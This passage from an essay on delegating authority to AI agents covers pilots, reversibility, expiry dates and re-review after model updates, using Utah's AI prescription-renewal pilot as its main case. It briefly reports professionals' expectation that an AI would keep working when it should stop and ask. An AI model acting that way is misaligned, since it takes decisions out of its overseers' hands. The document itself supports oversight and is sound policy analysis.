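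These results are hard to apply directly. The designer has to know how informative the inputs are, and a free conversation with a patient could reveal almost anything. It is easier to control how much an input reveals by, for example, replacing exact ages with age bands. The model also covers only one round of decisions. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how a designer should learn about an AI's alignment over time, when delegating early gives information but risks harm.

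Utah's limits, by contrast, mostly reduce the harm that a wrong decision can do, regardless of what the AI knows. The state restricts which drugs can be renewed and for how long.

### Reversibility and expiry dates

A pilot is worth paying for only when full delegation is costly to undo. In the hiring example, the company could skip the pilot, hand over everything, look at the same signal after a tenth of the hires, and take hiring back if the signal is bad. This saves the pilot's extra cost of 0.5. But half the time the signal is bad and the company has to pay to take hiring back, for example to hire and train new recruiters. The pilot is better if that would cost more than 1. Keeping the old team on for a few months may cost less than either running the pilot or rebuilding the team.

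The right kind of review also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. A weekly check after the fact may be enough for an acne cream, since the likely side effects are redness and peeling. But Doctronic's original list of drugs also included apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a heart drug. Flecainide was one of the two heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial, though doctors still use it for some irregular heartbeats. A physician who finds a mistake a week later can cancel the rest of the supply but can't undo the doses already taken. The state could keep advance review for such drugs and relax it for vitamins, but the agreement's phases apply to the whole list alike. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

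People can also divide a single long task into stages. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The professionals expected the AI to keep going when it should stop and ask, so they added compulsory check-ins. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should first produce a rough draft and do a quick test run of the whole project, which would reveal misunderstandings before days of work depended on them. The professionals did not run their instructions, so the study shows what they wanted but not how well it would work.

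An expiry date ends the agent's authority unless someone decides to renew it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months, and either the state's AI office or the company can end it sooner for any reason. Nolla's pilot lasts a year and could be extended for two more. Without an expiry date, an agent tends to keep its authority because nobody has a reason to ask whether it should.

The date has to allow for the delay in results. If the hiring company gave its agent authority for 12 months, on the last day it would have results for only half of the agent's hires. The company could renew the agent's authority for the same work while waiting for the rest, but would have little reason to expand it. If results took a full year, the company would have almost none when it had to decide.

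### When the model changes

An agent earns authority with a particular model, and the developer may then change that model. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

Doctronic's plan includes regular updates, but the patient counts in its review phases don't restart when the system changes. Adam Oskowitz, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some referrals too cautious. If the system approved all of those requests instead, the share of requests approved would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the 91% agreement rate covers only the old approvals. The additional approvals would be for cases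 that the system used to refer, so it would have no track record of approving them.

Restarting from phase one after every update would be safest for patients, but it could keep an agent in its pilot forever. Doctronic's first phase had already lasted seven months, so a company that updated its model every three months would never reach the second phase. Developers would then have a reason to put off useful fixes.

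A workable rule would tie how much authority the agent loses to how much its decisions change. The company could measure this by running the new model on stored cases before releasing it. If the new model made the same decision as the old one in 98% of 1,250 past renewals, a physician would have only 25 changed decisions to review. If those looked sound, the agent could keep its authority, with extra checks on similar cases for a while. If the new model changed a tenth of the decisions, or approved a kind of case that the old model always referred, the affected kinds of case should go back to advance review.

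This test is weaker for an agent that asks its own questions, such as an AI interviewer. A company could also run the new model in shadow mode on live requests, but having two models interview every patient would annoy the patients. So a short return to phase one is reasonable for a completely new model, even if the model agrees with the old one on nearly every stored case.
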